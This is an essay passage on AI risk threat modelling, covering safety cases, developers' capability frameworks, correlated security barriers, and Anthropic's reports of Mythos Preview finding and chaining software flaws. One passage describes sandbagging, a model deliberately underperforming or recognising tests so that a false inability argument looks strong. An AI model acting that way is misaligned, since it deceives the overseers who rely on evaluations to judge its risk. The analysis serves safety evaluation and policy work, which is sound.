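Even if no argument is certain, the formula need not let every fear into the threat model. Ord and colleagues gave the example of dropping a pencil, which nobody can prove won't destroy the world. They argued that since nobody can name a way for this to happen, *not* dropping the pencil seems just as likely to destroy the world, so the two risks cancel out.

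The bank's result depends heavily on the risk it assigns to the case where the argument is flawed, so the bank can use a more practical test.

| Risk if the argument is flawed | Total risk |
|---|---|
| 30% | 3.1% |
| 3% | 0.39% |
| 0.3% | 0.12% |
| 0.1% | 0.10% |

Anyone who assigns a number near the top of the table has to justify it by describing how the harm would happen. For the voice check, a thief could copy a customer's voice, phone the bank, pass the check and move the money. Only the copying was thought impossible. Someone worried that the bank's spreadsheet program might empty the vault could not list similar steps.

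This helps, but it doesn't make the formula objective. People who can tell a vivid story will choose 30 percent, while people who dislike the conclusion will choose 0.3 percent. Ord and colleagues admitted that nobody had much idea what the number should be for the collider. An estimated risk of one in a billion can rise a great deal but can hardly fall, so the objection that uncertainty could just as well lower a risk as raise it applies only to middling estimates.

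Ord and colleagues also applied the method to their own paper. If the bank thinks there is a 90 percent chance that they are wrong and that it should accept its security team's figure of 0.1 percent, its estimate becomes 0.9 × 0.1% + 0.1 × 3.1%, or about 0.4 percent, which is still four times the team's figure.

It is best to check an argument for impossibility another way, and in software the easiest check is often to attempt the attack. In April 2026 Anthropic described a 17-year-old flaw in the operating system FreeBSD that let an attacker write past the end of a block of memory. The system normally places a guard value there that reveals such overwriting, but the compiler added guards only to functions that used a certain type of data, and this function used another. An engineer who read the code and assumed the guard was present might have called the flaw harmless.

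The attacker also needed to know two facts about the server, which seemed to require searching through about 4.3 billion possibilities. Claude Mythos Preview found that anyone could get one of them, and nearly all of the other, by sending the server a particular request. A risk estimate based on 4.3 billion guesses would therefore have been useless, even if the arithmetic was correct.

### Barriers that fall together

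Most threat models list several barriers, and multiplying their chances of failure can make an attack look nearly impossible. Suppose that a thief who telephones the bank has to sound like the customer, answer personal questions and talk a clerk into making an exception. As an illustration, give each barrier a 10 percent chance of falling to machines within some period. If the barriers fail independently, the chance that all of them fall is

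0.1 × 0.1 × 0.1 = 0.001

or 0.1 percent. But one general advance in language and speech could defeat all three. If that advance is itself 5 percent likely, the chance that all three fall is about 5 percent, fifty times higher. Each barrier, taken alone, still has the same 10 percent chance of falling, so an engineer who examined them one at a time would notice nothing wrong.

Another barrier of the same kind would hardly help. If the bank also asked callers to describe a recent purchase, the same advance would defeat that check too, and the figure would stay at about 5 percent. A barrier that depends on something else would help much more. Suppose the bank holds large payments to new accounts for a day and calls the customer back on a number it already has. If this safeguard fails 10 percent of the time for unrelated reasons, the figure falls to 0.5 percent.

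Nobody knows how likely a single advance is to give machines several skills at once, but language models have already done this. Within a few years, the same systems learned to converse, program and imitate a sender's style. A threat model written in 2018 that counted these skills as separate obstacles would have been far too optimistic.

Barriers that work by being tedious, however different they look, all rely on the attacker running out of patience or money, so a defender who has five of them and no hard barriers may in effect have only one. In April 2026, Anthropic advised re-examining such defences. In one of its examples, Mythos Preview took a known flaw that let an attacker change single bits of memory and turned it into full control of a Linux machine in half a day, for under $1,000.

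Layering different kinds of defence worked better. After several thousand scans of the Linux kernel, Mythos Preview had found many flaws that it could trigger remotely, but it could not turn any of them into a working attack. Anthropic attributed this to the kernel's layered defences. Mythos Preview succeeded only when it already had a user account on the machine, by linking two, three or sometimes four flaws.

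A conclusion is safer when it rests on independent arguments. The main safety assessment for the Large Hadron Collider argued that any black holes the collider produced would evaporate. It added that if black holes did not evaporate, those created by cosmic rays would already have destroyed dense stars that astronomers can still see. The evidence from the stars would hold even if the argument about evaporation were wrong. But if the same team uses the same tools to run ten tests, and all ten show that a model cannot hack, the results are closer to one argument than to ten.

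### Safe because it can't

AI developers began to write such arguments down in 2024, in documents called safety cases. A safety case is a structured argument, with evidence, that the risk from a system is acceptable, and industries such as nuclear power had used them for decades. Clymer, Gabrieli and colleagues (2024), in *Safety Cases*, sorted the possible arguments about AI by what they rely on:

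- inability: the system could not cause a catastrophe even if it or its users tried
- control: it could, but outside measures would stop it
- trustworthiness: it could, but it reliably won't
- deference: AI advisers that have earned trust judge it to be safe

An inability argument is the simplest to make, because nobody has to understand the system's motives or show that its safeguards hold. *Safety case template for frontier AI* (Goemans, Buhl and colleagues, 2024) sets out what one would look like for hacking. The developer starts from the claim that the model poses no unacceptable cyber risk and breaks it into narrower claims until each is specific enough to test. The developer then lists the ways the model could help cause serious damage. For each one, the developer picks proxy tasks, which are safer exercises that stand in for the real attack, and shows that the model fails them.

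Suppose the harm is shutting down a power company, and the proxy task is taking over a small practice network. If a model can't do the easier task, it presumably can't do the harder one. This reasoning holds if the developer has listed every important route to the harm, the harm requires the skill that the exercise tests, the testers got the best out of the model, and nobody later improves it with better tools. If each of these conditions is 95 percent likely to hold, independently of the others, the argument has a 0.95^4, or 81 percent, chance of being sound. That leaves a 19 percent chance of a flaw to put into Ord's formula.

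The persuasion experiments show how the second condition can fail, since o3 persuaded people without the planning skill that the game with the bot tested.

For a while, developers relied mostly on inability arguments, which hold that a system is safe because it cannot do serious harm. OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025), the second version of its rules on dangerous capabilities, acknowledged that "our models' own limitations" had until then given the company confidence that its models were safe to release, and that the company expected this to end soon. *Safety cases for frontier AI* (2024) had also predicted that developers would begin with inability arguments and would need others once their systems crossed dangerous thresholds.

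### When nobody could rule it out

In May 2025 Anthropic released Claude Opus 4 under AI Safety Level 3, a stronger set of protections than any of its earlier models had. These were meant to make the model harder to steal and harder to misuse for chemical, biological or nuclear weapons. Anthropic had not found that the model needed them. Its policy required them if a model reached the capability threshold, but also if the company had "not yet determined" that the model was far enough below it, so doubt was now a reason to apply the protections.

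Preparation made this possible. *Activating AI Safety Level 3 Protections* (2025) reports that Anthropic had started building the protections while its best model, Claude Sonnet 3.7, did not require them. They included programs that block dangerous requests and answers. TechRepublic's *Anthropic Future-Proofs New AI Model With Rigorous Safety Rules* mentions limits on outgoing network traffic, which make it harder to copy the model out of Anthropic's network. Anthropic later judged the cost reasonable, so the precaution would have been defensible even if Opus 4 had turned out harmless.

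Anthropic (2026) looked back on the policy in February and described a "zone of ambiguity". Its models passed most of its quick biology tests, so it could no longer argue strongly that the risk was low, but passing those tests did not show that the risk was high. Anthropic had also supported a long laboratory trial, and the results were unclear. Such studies took so long that a stronger model was out by the time they finished.

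A model that fails an easy test almost certainly can't do the real task, but passing shows little except that a harder test is needed. Each harder test takes longer and costs more. OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework*, from May 2026, makes the same point about the company's own evaluations and adds that OpenAI has treated models as over a threshold when it could not rule this out.

In *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026), published on 7 August, OpenAI reported that tests over the previous few days had shown large advances in an upcoming model, Astra. The night before publication, it had concluded that it could not rule out the "critical" level for hacking, the highest on its scale. A model at that level can find and exploit unknown flaws in many well-defended systems without human help. OpenAI's 2025 framework required it to halt further development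 at that level until it had specified adequate safeguards, which it had not yet done when it wrote the rule. Because a company may learn of a capability within a few days, it needs to prepare its response in advance.

Tests are even less reassuring if a model can tell when it is being tested. *What Anthropic's Mythos Preview Tells Us About AI Loss of Control Risk* (Verma and Tkeshelashvili, 2026) argues that policymakers should worry about this as well as about misuse by hackers. Sandbagging, in which a model does worse on purpose, would make a false inability argument look strong. OpenAI's framework suggests assuming the highest score the model might have reached if it had tried.

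The July version of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) still allows inability arguments about sabotage that would permanently and substantially raise the odds of a later global catastrophe. While the danger is "merely plausible", a developer can rely heavily on a model's limitations to argue that it won't carry out such sabotage. As the risk becomes harder to rule out, the developer has to add monitoring, restrictions and evidence about how the model tends to behave.

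In the same policy, Anthropic also dropped an important promise to keep the risk from its own models acceptably low whatever its competitors did. Its reason is that if careful companies stopped while others went on, the least careful would set the pace. It now separates what it will do alone from what it thinks the whole industry should do, and it must explain in its regular risk reports whether the benefits of its models justify the risks. It still promises to delay a highly capable model if it has clear evidence that no competitor is close to having one.

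*Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, an assessment by the AI policy research centre GovAI, concludes that it is better to be honest about such limits than to keep commitments that a company won't follow. That seems right, but outsiders could check a company against a fixed line, at least roughly. A judgement that benefits exceed risks is much harder to check when the company making it earns money from the benefits.

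Once a model has a dangerous skill, its developer can restrict who uses it, as Anthropic did with Mythos Preview. Just Security, a website on law and national security, warned that this "only buys time" because other companies would build similar models. It also reported that at least one group had already gained unauthorised access through an Anthropic supplier.

### Which skills get onto the list

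These methods apply only to skills that somebody has decided to watch. Under its 2025 framework, OpenAI tracks a capability if the risk it creates meets five criteria. The right-hand column applies these criteria to persuasion, using the evidence available by late 2026.

| Criterion | What it requires | Persuasion |
|---|---|---|
| Plausible | A traceable path from the skill to severe harm | Yes, for example by talking an operator into granting access |
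| Measurable | Tests that closely track the potential for harm | Partly: tests measure changes of opinion and small donations |
| Severe | Thousands of people dead or gravely injured, or hundreds of billions of dollars in damage | Doubtful for one campaign, conceivable for loss of control |
| Net new | Not achievable at that scale or cost with the tools of 2021 | Yes, cheap conversation with millions of people is new |
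| Instantaneous or irremediable | The harm is felt at once or cannot be repaired | Opinions mostly drift back, but an election result stands |

In April 2025, OpenAI dropped persuasion from the list of risks its framework tracks, but kept biological and chemical weapons, hacking and AI that improves itself. It wrote that persuasion's risks did not fit its criteria and that many of them needed solutions from society as a whole, and it stressed that the framework covers only severe harms. OpenAI said it would handle persuasion instead by restricting the use of its products for political campaigning and by investigating misuse.

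Fortune (2025) reported that the new framework divided safety experts. Some praised its clearer categories, while others, including the former OpenAI researcher Steven Adler, were concerned. Zvi Mowshowitz, in *OpenAI Preparedness Framework 2.0*, objected in particular to the removal of persuasion. He agreed that society has to respond to many of persuasion's dangers but did not think this relieved OpenAI of responsibility. The framework's first version had described a critical level at which a model could persuade almost anyone to act against their own interest, and he could not see why a company would stop looking for that. He also had o3, OpenAI's own model, assess the company's reasoning. Its assessment was that the reasoning was "logically coherent but strategically unconvincing" and that OpenAI should restore persuasion at least as a subject for research.

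OpenAI had a reasonable case for removing the threshold. A test before release can't distinguish a charity's appeal from a swindler's, because both use the same skill. An investigator who sees a thousand fake accounts can tell them apart. Nobody had shown a model anywhere near the critical level, either. But low risk today is a reason to set the threshold far above current capabilities rather than remove it. The experiments in which models beat champion debaters came out a little over a year later.

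The framework still covers some aspects of persuasion. OpenAI lists two relevant subjects for research: "long-range autonomy", which includes the ability to trick people when an attack requires it, and undermining safeguards, which covers deception. Neither has a capability level at which OpenAI must hold back a model.

Other institutions moved in the opposite direction. In July 2025 the European Union published a code of practice for general-purpose AI that names harmful manipulation as one of four risks that developers of the most advanced models must assess. This category includes attempts to influence large populations or "high-stakes decision-makers". The second case matters most for human control. In September 2025 Google DeepMind added a threshold for models that someone could use to change beliefs and behaviour in high-stakes settings on a scale that causes severe harm.

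OpenAI signed the European code, so its May 2026 governance framework covers harmful manipulation. The framework defines three levels of capability for hacking and three for weapons, but none for manipulation, where OpenAI calls its approach "exploratory". OpenAI still thinks monitoring after release works better than testing before it. But it can monitor only models that run on its own computers, and it has also released models that people can download.

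The document sets a much lower threshold for severe harm than the 2025 framework does, but it still requires a single incident with more than 50 deaths or $1 billion in losses. A million separate frauds of $1,000 each would also cost $1 billion, but they would not count. Threat models built around catastrophes will keep missing this kind of harm, so banks and police forces need their own threat models.

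### Preparing before there is evidence

People who agree about all of this still disagree about when to act. Eliezer Yudkowsky argued in *There's No Fire Alarm for Artificial General Intelligence* (2017) that waiting for a clear sign is a mistake, because there won't be one. He drew on a 1968 experiment in which smoke seeped into a room where people were filling in questionnaires. Of the people who were alone, 75 percent reported the smoke, compared with 10 percent of those sitting with two actors who ignored it. Yudkowsky thinks a fire alarm works less by informing people of a fire than by letting them leave without looking foolish, and that nothing will do the same for AI.

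He had also asked a panel of prominent researchers to name the least impressive thing they were very confident AI could not do within two years. After a silence, they named emptying a dishwasher without breaking anything and scoring 80 or 90 percent on puzzles like Etzioni's about the trophy. He took their hesitation as a sign that experts could not see even two years ahead. Both predictions held, but a program scored 90 percent on the puzzles in 2019, only about half a year after the deadline.

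The best support for early preparation comes from cryptography, and Anthropic used it in its April 2026 advice. In 2006, the US standards institute began work on a replacement for a widely used family of hash functions, which produce short fingerprints of data. The old family was still unbroken twenty years later, so the replacement has not yet been needed. In 2016, the institute began work on post-quantum encryption, knowing that a quantum computer able to break existing encryption was probably more than a decade away. Operators of sensitive US systems therefore had new encryption to switch to when the National Security Agency told them to hurry in December 2026.

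Another advantage of this position is that it doesn't depend on exact dates. Schneier on Security's *What Anthropic’s Mythos Means for the Future of Cybersecurity* (2026) argues that it hardly matters whether models learned to find software flaws last year or will learn next year, since it had been clear for some time that they soon would. The difficulty is choosing what to prepare for. Cryptographers had one well-defined system to replace, whereas someone preparing for "AI" in 2017 could have spent a lot of money on the wrong thing.

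To limit that burden, Holden Karnofsky, who later joined Anthropic, suggested in *If-Then Commitments for AI Risk Reduction* (2024) that developers promise in advance to put specific safeguards in place if a model acquires a specific skill. They would also promise to delay the model if the safeguards are not ready. For instance, if a model could guide a beginner through making a chemical or biological weapon, its developer would have to make it very hard to steal or trick. Sceptics who think this will never happen and people who expect it next year can both sign the promise without giving up much or settling their disagreement first.

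Anthropic's policy was built on this idea, and its February review is the best evidence on how well it works. The promises pushed the company to build safeguards, and OpenAI and Google DeepMind soon adopted similar frameworks. But an if-then promise needs a condition that people can recognise and a response that they can carry out. In biology, the threshold turned out to be a range rather than a clear point, which made it hard to tell whether a model had crossed it. At the highest levels, the response may be impossible, since the research institute RAND considers it "currently not possible" to protect a model from the most capable spies. Anthropic had also hoped that a model crossing a threshold would persuade governments to act, but ambiguous results don't persuade them.

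### Building resilience

Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, computer scientists at Princeton, argue in *AI as Normal Technology* (2025) that AI will spread through society slowly enough for institutions to adapt, as they did to electricity. They want policymakers to gather evidence about harm as it occurs and to build resilience, meaning the capacity to withstand and recover from damage, whatever its cause. They distrust measures that depend on a forecast of superintelligence, since these could concentrate power in a few companies and make society more fragile if the forecast is wrong.

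Defences belong where misuse can be detected. A model asked to write a persuasive email can't distinguish marketing from fraud, but the email provider can see that the same sender has written to 50,000 strangers, and the bank can see an unusual payment. These defences work against humans, today's models and models that nobody has built yet. The bank can delay a suspicious transfer without first settling what machines can do.

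Much of Anthropic's advice to defenders in April 2026 would be useful even if models stopped improving. The company told organisations to install security updates faster, automate the routine part of responding to break-ins, and plan for serious flaws in products that their makers no longer support. It also advised defenders to start searching their own code with the weaker models already on sale, partly because people need time to learn how.

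Resilience works best when the first harms are small and repairable. Banks survived the first voice frauds and could change their checks afterwards. Resilience is much weaker when the first demonstration of a capability is also the disaster, as it would be with a new epidemic, or when the damage is done before anyone notices, as with encrypted messages that a spy has recorded. It also depends on evidence arriving early enough to use. Within a few months, Anthropic's models went from almost never exploiting Firefox flaws to doing so often. An organisation that waits for proven harm and then takes two years to respond will always be defending against old models.

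Narayanan and Kapoor could answer that this is a reason to respond faster rather than to trust predictions, and for most frauds and break-ins they would be right.

### Weighing probability and cost

The remaining position treats a missing skill like any other uncertain protection. It recommends replacing a barrier if

p × L × r > c

Here p is the chance that the barrier fails in a given year, L is the loss if it does, r is the share of the loss that a replacement would prevent, and c is the yearly cost of the replacement. In another invented example, the bank would lose £100 million if machines defeated its voice check, and a better check would prevent 90 percent of this for £2 million a year. At the security team's own estimate of 1 in 1,000, the replacement saves £90,000 a year on average and isn't worth buying. At 3.1 percent, which includes the chance of a flawed argument, it saves about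 £2.8 million a year, which is more than it costs.

Under this method, preparation is justified only if p × L × r covers its cost. The method can therefore lead to a decision not to prepare, which the other two rarely do. A hospital that had followed Hinton's advice on radiologists, for example, would have prepared too early.

The obvious objection is that nobody knows p, and Narayanan and Kapoor have argued that estimates of the chance of human extinction from AI are too unreliable to guide policy. For ordinary decisions the bank can get around this by turning the sum round and asking how likely failure would have to be:

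p = c / (L × r) = 2 / 90 ≈ 2.2%

Threat modelers then need to decide only whether they can be confident that the chance is below 2.2 percent. In 2015, a careful engineer could perhaps have been that confident that no machine would copy a voice within a year, but not in 2023.

This method stops working when the loss is enormous. Ord and colleagues applied a similar one to the collider. If society would accept an average of 1,000 deaths from running the machine, and a disaster would kill all 6.5 billion people then alive, the chance of disaster must be below about 1 in 6.5 million. Even if only 1 in 10,000 such safety arguments is flawed, the chance of disaster given a flaw would have to be below 0.15 percent, and nobody could show that it was. The calculation shows that an independent argument or an outside check is worth more than further calculation of the same kind, though it doesn't settle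 whether to build such a machine.

For the bank, the different methods fit into one entry in a threat model. The old entry might have been "voice check: machines cannot copy a voice". A better one would look like this:

| Question | Entry |
|---|---|
| What is the claim? | No program available today passes the voice check |
| Why believe it? | Present methods fail; no proof or physical limit rules it out |
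| What happens if it is wrong? | A caller can empty an account |
| What would fail along with it? | Personal questions; the clerk's impression of the caller |
| What would still stand? | One-day delay on large payments; call-back to a known number |
| How likely must failure be to justify a replacement? | 2.2% a year |
| How long would a replacement take? | 12 months |
| When is the next test? | Every three months, with the newest voice software |

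The last two rows matter most for timing. If a program that can pass the check appeared the day after a test, the bank could take three months to notice it and another twelve to replace the check. A bank that waited for a test to fail could therefore be exposed for up to 15 months, and the delay and the call-back would have to keep working throughout that time.
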